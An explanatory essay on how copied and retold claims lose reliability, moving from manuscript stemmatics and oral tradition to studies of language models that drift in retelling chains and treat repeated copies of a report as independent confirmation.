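Swapped digits are a rather poor indicative error. Two typists can easily make the same swap, which editors call coincident error, and a local reader who knows the bridge can swap the digits back. The two manuscripts of Seneca that share *actibus* also both have *nimium* ("a lot") for the rarer word *mimum* ("mime"). Paolo Chiesa says in Roelli's handbook that this agreement would prove nothing on its own, because each scribe could have independently replaced an unusual word with a familiar one.

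The usual remedy is to collect more errors. A long series of small agreements, spread over the whole text, is unlikely to be chance, especially if it supports the same grouping as a few striking mistakes. But this takes a long text. Paolo Trovato reports in the same handbook that Marchetti studied five manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia* and the copies professional scribes made from them, and found only about one new significant error in every 800 lines. A letter or a lyric poem may contain none. A single date is even shorter, so one would have to compare the rest of what two web pages say about the bridge to find out whether they took 1931 from the same place.

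Contamination is the mixing of readings from more than one source in a single copy, and Maas thought there was no remedy for it. If the writer of C had compared his finished page with A and changed 1931 to 1913, C would no longer have the error that connects it to B, and an editor might take C for an independent witness to the correct date. Careful scribes were the most likely to consult a second book, and the better they used it, the fewer errors they left for an editor to find.

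Later scholars found partial solutions. Jacques Froger, a Benedictine monk who wrote on automating the method in 1968, proposed counting agreements. If a witness agreed with one family in 15 places and with a rival family in one, he took the first family as its main source, with a probability of 15/16, or 94%. The rule is sensible, but that figure is a share of agreements, and it equals a probability only if every agreement is equally good evidence.

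Some scribes switched to copying from a different manuscript partway through, perhaps because the first was incomplete. According to Trovato, this happened in more than 15% of the manuscripts of the *Commedia*. An editor who notices the change can treat the two parts as separate witnesses.

A manuscript from a poor family sometimes has a correct reading that no medieval scribe could have guessed. The Italian classicist Sebastiano Timpanaro inferred that the scribe had consulted a copy from a branch that is now lost, and he called this "extra-stemmatic contamination". Editors therefore have good reason not to ignore poor manuscripts. The explanation is risky, though, because a lost manuscript can account for almost anything that doesn't fit a tree.

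The Greek New Testament is an extreme case, with more than 5,000 manuscripts and centuries of scribes who compared one copy with another. Gerd Mink, a scholar in Münster, developed the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method for it. At each place where the witnesses differ, the editors draw a small tree showing which reading probably gave rise to which. A program then compares the witnesses in pairs. If one of a pair more often has the earlier reading, it becomes a potential ancestor of the other. A witness can have several ancestors, so the method allows for contamination. It also helps detect coincident errors. If manuscripts share a reading but are otherwise not closely related, scribes probably arrived at it more than once.

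In the program's output, surviving witnesses stand in for lost ones, and every link depends on the editors' earlier decisions about which reading came first. The output is therefore not a history of who copied which book. Editors can see the consequences of their decisions and revise them, but the program has no independent way to check those decisions.

### Bédier's two-branched trees

Joseph Bédier, a pupil of Gaston Paris, edited a short Old French poem, the *Lai de l'ombre*, in 1890 and drew a tree with two main branches. Paris reviewed the edition and proposed three. By the time Bédier returned to the poem in 1913, he had noticed that nearly all editors of Old French texts drew trees with two. *The silva portentosa of stemmatology* (2016) gives his 1928 count as 105 two-branched trees out of 110 (95%), and Trovato reports the same figure. Scholars who counted other collections found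 the same pattern.

With three branches, an editor can generally follow two against one, but with only two, every disagreement at the top of the tree is a tie. The editor then has to choose by judgement, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Bédier suspected that editors wanted this freedom, and Hoenen's *Silva portentosissima* lists it as one of the two reasons Bédier gave for two-branched trees. The other was a habit of thinking in twos, since an editor who sorts readings into good and bad tends to keep merging groups until only two remain. Bédier's solution was to print one good manuscript, correcting only the most glaring errors.

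The best reply is that a stemma shows only how the surviving copies are related, and the tree of all the copies ever made, including those now lost, may have had a quite different shape. Michael Weitzman simulated the copying and loss of manuscripts by computer. In one run, three lines of descent from a copy still had surviving manuscripts in 1287, but one of the three had none by 1500. An editor working from the remaining copies would draw two branches, which would be correct for those copies.

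Trovato and Vincenzo Guidi tested the same idea on a real tree with three branches, the early printed editions of Sannazaro's *Arcadia*. They removed between 10% and 90% of the editions at random. Small losses changed little, but when they removed 70% or more, the tree had at least a 60% chance of losing its thinner branches and being left with two. Losses this large are realistic, since Trovato found that between 73% and 100% of the copies had vanished for early printed books whose original print runs are on record.

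Critics objected that printed editions do not descend from one another as manuscripts do. Trovato answers that a model only has to reproduce the features that matter, which here are a lopsided tree and heavy losses, and Weitzman's simulations of manuscripts support him. But a probability of 60% is a lower limit, and it would have to be much higher in most traditions to produce 105 trees out of 110. Loss probably explains a large part of Bédier's finding, and editors' habits may well explain some of the rest.

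The explanation also doesn't help an editor faced with a tie. Guidi and Trovato found that after heavy losses, both surviving branches often belonged to a single branch of the original tree. In such cases the archetype is far from the author's text, and even a perfect reconstruction of it would include every mistake made before it.

### Trees drawn by software

Textual scholars have borrowed programs that biologists use to reconstruct the descent of species from inherited changes. Maximum parsimony looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes to explain all the differences between copies. Neighbour-joining first converts those differences into distances, then links near neighbours step by step. Because these programs use every variant, not just the ones an editor has judged to be errors, they avoid the circularity at first.

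An editor building a family tree of manuscripts has to decide which end of the tree is the oldest. Henri Quentin, a Benedictine, met this difficulty in the 1920s while working on the Latin Bible. He compared manuscripts three at a time to find the one in the middle. If A agrees sometimes with B and sometimes with C, but B and C hardly ever agree against A, then A stands between them. The text may have passed from B through A to C, from C through A to B, or from A to both. Counting agreements cannot distinguish these possibilities, so an editor has to judge which readings came first.

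Many of the software programs split branches only in two, so their trees are not evidence about Bédier's problem. They also tend to put all the surviving copies at the tips, as if none could be the parent of another.

Results on real texts vary. For the Middle Dutch *Martijn Trilogy*, a statistical method from biology produced a tree that closely matched one editors had drawn by hand in 1918. Tree-building programs were of little use for the *Liber Aurelii*, a medieval medical text. Incomplete manuscripts and contamination often cause problems. Agreement with an older tree is encouraging, but nobody knows the true tree, so both could be wrong in the same way.

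### Copies whose true tree is known

To get round this, researchers asked volunteers to copy texts by hand and recorded who copied from whom. Matthew Spencer and colleagues published the first such artificial tradition in 2004, using an English version of *Parzival*. Their tradition has 21 copies of just under 1,000 words, and standard programs from biology reconstructed a tree fairly close to the true one. Philippe Baret and colleagues made another in the same year from a French text, with 13 copies.

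A third, called Heinrichi, is in old Finnish. It was the main test in a challenge that the University of Helsinki (2006) opened to the public. Contestants received the texts without the tree and had until April 2007 to reconstruct it. Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä, two of the organisers, published an account in 2009. They scored an entry by taking the copies three at a time and checking whether the proposed tree correctly showed which of two copies was closer to the third.

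The best programs got roughly three-quarters of these comparisons right on Heinrichi, where guessing would get about half. One of them used parsimony. Another, which the organisers had designed, used data compression, on the principle that two texts are probably close relatives if a computer can store both in little more space than one. A general-purpose program built on the same idea did relatively badly, and filling the gaps in the texts at random only partly solved its problem.

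A score of three-quarters is about halfway between guessing and a perfect tree. It is good enough to suggest families for an editor to examine, but not to settle a disputed reading. The score depends only on distances within the tree, so a program could score well without identifying which copy came first. The volunteers were also trying to copy accurately, whereas medieval scribes often rewrote what they copied, and a forger or a chatbot may rewrite all of it.

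### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022 a Russian chemist using a pseudonym pointed out that a scientific paper mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, searched for the phrase and found it in several others, mostly with authors from Iran. He suspected that it came from a two-column article from 1959. In that article, "vegetative" is in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that reads straight across the page would join them.

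Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase further, to two articles from the 1950s in which scanning had joined the columns. They also found it in papers from Iran published in 2017 and 2019, where the likely cause was different. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers.

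They then gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still had the error. Based on public information about the training data, Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

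An editor reasons the same way when dating a mistake by finding which copies lack it. The reasoning could mislead here because GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare phrases. GPT-2 might have failed to produce the phrase even if it had been in its training data. Where a developer has published the data, a direct search for matching text is better evidence.

The phrase probably arose at least twice, once from a scanned page and once from a dot, although it looks like an ideal indicative error because it seems too strange for two people to invent separately. A paper that contains it therefore need not descend from the 1959 article or from any other paper on the list. The phrase need not have come from a language model either, since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, after the 2017 and 2019 papers that contain it.

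The phrase is good evidence that no competent microscopist checked the sentence. It could have come from a translation, a plagiarised paper or a chatbot. Investigators treat it as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fake research, but the phrase alone does not show that anyone invented an experiment. To connect two particular papers, investigators would look for a second shared oddity, as they would with copied news stories. One article, since corrected, also had "extracellular cells" instead of "extracellular membrane". If another paper had both mistakes, a common source would be much more likely.

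The absence of the phrase proves even less, because a careful author could copy a whole paragraph and change "vegetative" to "scanning". Other people keep the mistake and find a meaning for it. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about one of the papers, which was about cellulose made by bacteria, a spokesperson replied that the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures. Elsevier later issued a correction.

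Researchers draw similar trees for the models themselves. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of 21 open models and identified all 69 related pairs. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared outputs instead and allowed for a model having several ancestors. When a model had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, their method found both 96% of the time.

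## Oral testimony and what retelling changes

Unlike a scribe, someone who retells a story from memory may change most of the wording while keeping the point. Historians who work with spoken accounts have found that retelling distorts some things in consistent ways. Psychologists have measured this by passing stories along chains of people. Researchers now do the same with language models, which also tend to reword what they pass on.

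### Who tells it, and to whom

Jan Vansina, a Belgian historian who began recording traditions in Central Africa in the 1950s, did much to persuade other historians that they could use such material. He distinguished oral history, reports of events within the speaker's lifetime, from oral tradition, reports passed down from earlier generations. A woman's account of a bridge opening she attended is oral history. It becomes oral tradition when her great-grandson repeats it after her death, when nobody can ask her what she saw.

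In *Oral Tradition as History* (1985), Vansina applies the rules of textual criticism to a recorded tradition, then examines the society that produced it. He asks who performs the tradition, for whom, and what the performer or the audience stands to gain. A court historian who recites a list of kings in front of the reigning king has good reason to leave out a usurper. In Vansina's view, a tradition always reflects both the past it describes and the present in which somebody tells it.

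He also asked whether anyone enforces exact repetition. In parts of Polynesia, listeners stopped the ceremony if they noticed a mistake, and in New Zealand people believed that a single slip could kill the performer. Vansina mentions a Hawaiian hymn of 618 lines that collectors found in identical form on two islands. The Brahmins who memorise the Rigveda, the oldest Hindu scripture, have a more technical safeguard. Besides reciting the words in order, they recite them in overlapping pairs (first and second, second and third, third and fourth), so that each word comes up once with the word before it and once with the word after it. A reciter who changes a word in one pair is likely to notice that it no longer matches the other.

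Most storytelling has no such controls. In the 1930s the American classicist Milman Parry recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia to learn how the Homeric poems were composed. His assistant Albert Lord described the results in *The Singer of Tales* (1960). The singers composed their songs as they sang rather than reciting them from memory, using formulas (stock phrases that fit the metre) and stock scenes such as the arming of a hero. Some insisted they repeated a song word for word, but their recorded performances differed. Avdo Međedović, the most gifted of them, listened to an unfamiliar song of 2,294 lines and then sang his own version in 6,313 lines.

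The method of shared errors works poorly on songs like these. Two singers may share a phrase because every singer in the region uses it, and there may never have been an original wording to reconstruct. Hadith transmitters fall between the singers and the reciters of the Rigveda, since they often passed on the meaning of a report in their own words.

### Missing centuries and extra kings

Vansina noticed that communities tend to know a good deal about their founders and the last few generations, but very little about the time between. He called this the floating gap because it moves forward as people die and their grandchildren forget them. The tellers may not notice the gap, and may place the founders just before their own great-grandparents.

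Henige (1971) argued in *Oral Tradition and Chronology* that oral tradition is perhaps weakest at keeping track of the length of the past. Societies without calendars often measure the past by lists of kings or ancestors, and he found similar distortions in such lists from the ancient Near East, India, Africa and Oceania. Tellers shorten a list by dropping people who no longer matter. Jack Goody and Ian Watt described a case from Gonja, a kingdom in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900 its founder was said to have had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become king. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later the founder was said to have had five sons.

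A list can also make the past seem longer than it was. Suppose it names twelve kings and describes each as the son of the one before. At 25 years to a generation, they would cover 300 years. If some were actually brothers or cousins, the twelve might belong to only four generations and cover 100 years.

### When tellers have read the book

Feedback occurs when people take information from a printed source into their oral tradition, where it then looks like independent confirmation of the source. For example, a newspaper misprints the year a bridge opened as 1931, and many years later a resident who read the article repeats that date to a historian. The historian now has a document and a witness that agree, but the witness got the date from the newspaper.

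The best-known case comes from Elmina, on the coast of Ghana. In 2001, Holsey asked residents about the history of their town, and many told her about King Kwamena Ansa (*Watch the Waves of the Sea*, 2011). In January 1482, a Portuguese captain asked the king for land to build on. The king told him to be like the waves, which reach the shore and go back. He eventually gave in, and the Portuguese built Elmina Castle. Portuguese chronicles also describe the meeting, which could suggest that local memory had preserved it independently for five centuries.

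Henige (1973), in *The Problem of Feedback in Oral Tradition*, argued instead that the king had entered Elmina's tradition from print. He first appears in the town's own lists of rulers in the 1920s and 1930s. An Elmina man who wrote at length about the town's origins in a letter of 1903 showed no knowledge of him. But the chronicler João de Barros had described the king in the sixteenth century, an English book of 1803 drew on Barros, and a history of the Gold Coast published in 1915 drew on that book. Many people on this coast could read, and they had a motive for finding more kings, because disputes over land and succession under British rule depended on tradition. In a dispute of 1917, one chief argued that the Komenda chieftaincy outranked its rival because it had had thirteen kings and the other only three.

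Feedback is a reason to count two sources as one, but it doesn't make the story false. The meeting of 1482 probably took place, although Henige thinks that the man, if he was a king at all, ruled the neighbouring state of Fetu. People at Komenda assembled a tradition from various printed sources and dated the founding of the chieftaincy almost correctly, because one of the books was by a Dutch trader who had been there at the time.

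To detect feedback, historians look for versions recorded before the book was available, or for mistakes that could only have come from the book. They can't always find such evidence, and scholars disagree about how much feedback explains. *Islamic Feedback*, a reply to Henige about West African traditions, argues that when a story is part of a state's ritual, the ritual is evidence that the story is old, even if later religious change has altered it.

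### The death of Luigi Trastulli

On 17 March 1949, steelworkers in the Italian town of Terni left their factory to protest the North Atlantic Treaty. Police killed one of them, Luigi Trastulli, who was 21. When the oral historian Alessandro Portelli interviewed people in Terni decades later, many said he had died in October 1953, when the steelworks dismissed some 2,000 workers and residents fought the police in the streets.

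Documents from 1949 prove that Luigi Trastulli was killed that year, but many people later dated his death to 1953. In *The Death of Luigi Trastulli* (1991), Portelli argued that the workers were humiliated that they had been unable to respond to the killing when it happened. In his account, moving it to 1953 gave Trastulli a larger cause to die for and connected his death to a fight in which they had hit back. If he is right, the error is good evidence of what the death meant to the town, though it is no evidence of when it happened.

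Some tellers may simply have confused two clashes with the police that happened four years apart. Portelli's interpretation is more convincing where the tellers changed other details to suit the new date, since confusion alone would not explain those changes.

A textual critic who found the same wrong date in a dozen manuscripts would suspect a common source. The people of Terni who gave the date as 1953 may have picked it up from one another, or they may have arrived at it separately, because they had lived through the same defeat and had the same reasons to remember it differently. Either way, their accounts don't independently confirm the date.

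### Bartlett's chains

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported experiments on retelling in *Remembering* (1932). In his method of serial reproduction, one person reads a story and later writes it down from memory. A second person reads that version and does the same, and so on. Bartlett's most famous text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that his English participants found strange. As they passed it on, it became shorter and more like an English story. Unfamiliar details, including the ghosts in some versions, vanished or turned into familiar ones.

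Later experimenters used chains to find out which kinds of content survive. *From Storytelling to Facebook* reports 120 chains of three people for each kind of content tested. Half of the chains received a version of the story with one detail changed, for example to give an outbreak of disease a disgusting cause. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, people pass on negative information better than positive, social information better than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that don't. Psychologists also found that people recalled an urban legend better for a strict listener than for a lenient one.

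### The same game with language models

In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT summarise stories from several of these human experiments in short chains. It favoured much the same content as people did. They measured only how much of the original each summary retained, so their results don't cover what the model added. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* counted additions and found that people invent more than ChatGPT does.

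Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains. They gave 20 texts to six models and had each model rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, 50 times in a row. At every step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was, to see whether chains with different starting points converge on the same values, which they call an attractor.

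To find one, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial value: final = *I* + *s* × initial. The attractor lies at *I* / (1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − |*s*|. Suppose the final length is 300 characters plus 0.4 times the initial length. The attractor is then 500 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 and one of 100 grows to 340, both moving toward 500.

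Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies, so the differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell almost to zero within a few steps. Open-ended tasks had stronger attractors than rephrasing. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, strengthened the attractors when models rephrased or took inspiration from the text, but not when they continued it.

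None of these measures would detect a wrong date, so Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) checked the facts in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. A stronger model then broke each result into separate claims and compared these with the original. On news articles, accuracy fell four to five times as fast in chains through Thai as in chains through French. When two models took turns and each round passed through four other languages, about 5% of the claims matched the original after ten rounds.

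One of their articles began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round of translation through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number stayed the same while its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so a check for the number alone would have missed the errors.

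In this experiment, with the temperature close to zero, accuracy on the French route dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Stricter instructions in the prompt about preserving the meaning also reduced the damage.

### Where a long chain ends up

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites the theory of iterated learning, which predicts that if each learner sees only what the previous one produced, the content drifts away from the evidence and toward what the learners already expect. For example, suppose that each reteller copies a date correctly 90% of the time and otherwise writes the date that seems most plausible. The original date has a 35% chance of passing through ten retellings without a substitution, and about a 0.5% chance of passing through fifty. After fifty retellings, the date is almost useless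 as evidence about the event and mostly reflects what the retellers found plausible.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, observed something similar in how confident a text sounds. They wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 chains of 100 steps using Gemini 3.0 Flash. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and nearly all ended close to 4.4. A reader of the final texts would take them for ten sources in moderate agreement, although the model had produced that agreement.

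Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used shorter chains and realistic texts and found that most models raised a text's certainty more often than they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. These results are compatible with Ghafouri and Ferrara's, because real findings are often worded with "may" and "suggests" but seldom stated as mathematical certainties, so a shift toward the middle of the certainty scale mostly makes them sound more certain.

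When Belem and colleagues set the temperature to zero, rewrites changed the level of certainty more often, mostly upward. A low temperature prevents random departures from the text, but it probably also makes a model choose its most probable wording every time, even when that wording omits a hedge. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the level of certainty reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases were then about equally common.

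### What a summary of a summary loses first

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked 26 details in an invented news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. They told each model to share the important parts with the next. After 100 steps, the story had shrunk from 195 words to about 50, and about nine of the details were left. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

The name of the city survived in every chain. Sums of money and quantities also lasted well, but dates survived only 35% of the time and the council's vote count 30%. Hedges disappeared fastest, with half gone after one step. On average, half of the quotations and percentages were gone within three steps. The exact ranking may not hold for other texts, since the story contained only one place name and two hedges.

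Another of their experiments used a text that set out three views about data privacy and presented each as something people believe. By the end of the chains, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, and the text tended to present the subject as a framework with factors to balance, stated as fact rather than as what some people had argued.

Other researchers have found losses of this kind after a single step. *RECON* (2025) examined 100 of a search system's summaries of its evidence and found that 14 had lost information, including names, times and numbers. The system could often recover by searching again. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), programs that condense an AI agent's experiences into a long-term memory recorded hearsay as fact. The loss occurred when a language model rewrote the notes, not when the agent later looked them up.

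When a model summarises summaries, hedges and sources can disappear before the claim itself does. Suppose a local historian writes that, according to the town record, the bridge probably opened in 1913, although a builder's letter suggests 1914. A first summary might leave out "probably" and the letter, and a second might leave out the town record. The remaining sentence, "The bridge opened in 1913", is short and clear, but readers can't trace it to its source. They may even prefer this version. Ghafouri and Ferrara's human participants rated the texts from the end of the chains as more credible and polished than the originals, though they remembered fewer facts from the later texts.

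Such losses are not inevitable. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed work briefs of twelve facts each through six models in a row, with instructions to pass on everything. A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, and all of them when told to keep names and numbers word for word. A much smaller model kept between 61% and 82%. How much a message changes also depends heavily on the task. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three models in a row turned a technical report into an advertisement, and the results averaged between 5.67 and 7.33 on a ten-point scale of drift from the report.

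Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains. Nothing else in the brief could have revealed the mistake. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, about as often as the correct name did in unaltered chains.

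## When a second report counts as a second witness

A claim usually becomes less reliable each time somebody passes it on, and more reliable when somebody else confirms it. Simple formulas give the size of both effects, but each rests on assumptions that real reports often break. In several experiments from 2026, researchers compared language models with these formulas and found that many models treat copies of a report as confirmation of it.

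### What a chain loses

Suppose five people pass on a claim one after another, and each gets it right 90% of the time. Three rules for calculating the reliability of the whole chain give three different figures. In the table, *p* is the reliability of one person and *n* is the number of people.

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: the lowest *p* in the chain | 0.90 | The others fail only when the weakest person also fails |
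| Hooper's product: *p*^*n* | 0.59 | People fail independently, and no later mistake undoes an earlier one |
| Two-valued channel: 1/2 + (2*p* − 1)^*n*/2 | 0.66 | People fail independently, and the message is yes or no, so a mistake turns one into the other |

Hadith critics graded a chain by its weakest transmitter. If that grade is read as a probability, it is an upper limit on the chain's reliability, and it is close to the actual value only when one transmitter is much less reliable than the rest. With four transmitters at 0.99 and one at 0.60, the product is 0.58, close to the grade of 0.60. With five at 0.90, the product is 0.59, so a grade of 0.90 leaves out most of the risk.

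George Hooper, an English clergyman, published the product rule in 1699. It gives a 0.59 chance that all five people get the claim right. The remaining 0.41 is the chance that at least one person makes a mistake. This is slightly higher than the chance that the final version is wrong, because a second mistake can undo the first, as when the website owner in the bridge example accidentally swapped the digits of 1931 back to 1913. If the message can only be yes or no, any even number of mistakes restores it. The chance of two or four mistakes in five steps is 0.07, so the chance that the final version of such a message is right is 0.66.

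A date can go wrong in many ways, so a second mistake rarely restores it. If there are 100 possible years and every wrong year is equally likely, the chain ends with the right one 59.1% of the time, almost exactly Hooper's figure. As a chain grows, the channel's figure falls toward 0.5, where the message carries no information. Hooper's figure falls toward zero, which means the chain no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

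The probability that a claim is true also depends on how plausible it was beforehand, so none of these figures is that probability. Take a yes-or-no claim with a 10% chance of being true. If one person with a reliability of 0.9 reports that it is true, the chance rises to 50%, but if the same report is passed along a chain of five such people, it rises to only 18%.

The weakest assumption is often that people make mistakes independently. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase radiology reports, the models mostly erred toward greater certainty, and errors in the same direction accumulate instead of cancelling out.

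### What agreement adds

Each independent report in favor of a yes-or-no claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the report's reliability. If the odds start even and three independent reports each have a reliability of 0.65, each report multiplies the odds by about 1.86, which brings them to 6.4 to 1, a probability of 0.86. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 0.65.

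A claim can be believable or not depending on whether the reports of it are independent. If the claim had a 25% chance of being true beforehand, three independent reports raise that to 68%, while one report and two copies of it raise the chance to only 38%.

Hooper also had a rule for this case, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* witnesses is right. It gives 0.96, which is too high for a yes-or-no question. Three answers that agree are either all right or all wrong, but the rule also counts cases in which only one or two are right.

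The odds calculation assumes that the reports are independent, there are two possible answers, and mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because independent witnesses who are wrong will seldom choose the same wrong one. With eleven equally likely dates, three independent reports of the same date make that date 99.8% likely to be correct. For the same reason, a shared mistake suggests copying. Textual critics apply this principle to manuscripts, and *Data Fusion* (2015) applies it to databases.

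A reader who sees only the reports may be unable to tell whether the second is independent or a copy of the first. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved this for two agreeing reports with a reliability of 0.7. (In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many.) The probability that the claim is true is 0.70 if the second report is a copy and 0.845 if it is independent, yet the texts can be the same in either case. Anyone who estimates the probability from the texts and the reliability alone must therefore be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the cases. Similar wording is still a clue to copying, though a copyist can change the wording and two honest witnesses can happen to use the same words.

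### Between a copy and a witness

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Three reporters at a press conference all repeat the speaker's mistakes, but each makes separate slips in taking notes. In 1985 the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler gave a formula for such cases. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ, then *k* reports are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

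independent ones. With ρ at 0, this is *k*, and with ρ at 1, it is a single report. With ρ at 0.3, three reports are worth 1.9 and thirty-two are worth 3.1. No number of reports can be worth more than 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

The formula is exact for numerical estimates if their errors follow a bell curve and are equally large on average, every pair of reports has the same correlation, and that correlation is known. Bara derives the formula from a model in which every report contains the source's error plus the reader's own, so the correlation is the source's share of the total variance. Adding readers averages out their own errors but not the source's.

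Bara tested this with a small language model and short memos about 300 fictional companies. The model had to work out a company's revenue from the partial figures in a memo. Bara combined its estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With thirty-two estimates from the same memo, this fell to 26.3% because the range had become much too narrow. The problem disappeared when each estimate came from a different memo. With sixteen such estimates, the range contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time.

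Allowing for the shared memo kept the figure between 85% and 94%. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.719 between reading errors. Using both of Bara's estimates in the formula, thirty-two readings of one memo are worth about 1.2 independent reports.

Bara also tried to infer the number of memos by grouping reports with similar wording, but the groups mainly reflected the reports' style. Changing the reports' presentation shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of memos shifted it by only 0.04.

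### A second printing outweighs a better source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how language models choose between sources that disagree. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The two tables differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far this shifted the probability of each answer.

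The 13 models ranked types of source consistently. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put governments first. All 13 also tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed this ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and presented the social media version in three ways.

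- When its table appeared twice, under two usernames, all 13 models came to prefer it. The average shift was 33.9 percentage points.
- When its table appeared twice under the same username, the models again preferred it, and the shift was 30.0 points.
- When its table appeared once, with both usernames at the top, the shift was 6.2 points and the models kept their preference for the government.

Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second username. A model that counted sources would have ignored the repetition under one username and given the single table with two usernames as much weight as the two separate tables.

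Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The models are small or old by current standards and had to choose an answer without reasoning through the problem, so a newer model that reasons first might do better.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to train the effect away, using the small model Gemma 3 4B. They trained a copy of the model on prompts in which a table appeared twice, so that it would produce the probabilities the original model had produced when each table appeared once. A smaller part of the training kept its answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. They used newspapers and private individuals in the training examples, and governments and social media users in the test.

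This, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in the contest between governments and social media. In the contest between a government and a table with no source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

This teaches a model that an identical second table adds nothing, but not when a second report does add something. A model could pass the same test by ignoring all further evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used matched transcripts to teach models both to hold a belief steady when somebody relayed old evidence and to change it when new evidence arrived. Comparisons with control models indicated that the steadiness did not come from a general reluctance to update.

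### Three reprints of a lie

Outside the laboratory, repeated text often comes from ordinary publishing. Newspapers reprint agency stories, and journalists count all the reprints as one source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for pairs from different outlets with largely the same wording. Their program linked 18.9% of the articles to a copy in another outlet.

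They classified 150 of the linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant. Of these, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated, meaning one publisher had licensed the story to others. Another 27 were false matches, which shared only text such as a login page. Removing such text eliminated nearly all the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%. The real share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and the program cannot recognise thoroughly reworded stories.

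Metales and colleagues then gave four language models 80 false statements about invented people and asked whether each was true. The models accepted at most 1% of the statements when no report supported them. The table shows the percentage they accepted with different kinds of support. "Note" means a sentence explaining that all the reports reprinted one agency story, and "list" means a table that gave the same original source for each report.

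| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and note | Three copies and list | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 74 | 42 | 34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 82 | 88 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 49 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

Nobody could tell from background knowledge whether these statements were true, and the models accepted true statements about invented people at nearly the same rates. The changes between columns are therefore more informative than the percentages. Two reprints add no evidence, so the acceptance rate in the second column should match the first, but it was far higher for the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had already accepted nearly everything after one report, and the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to rule out chance.

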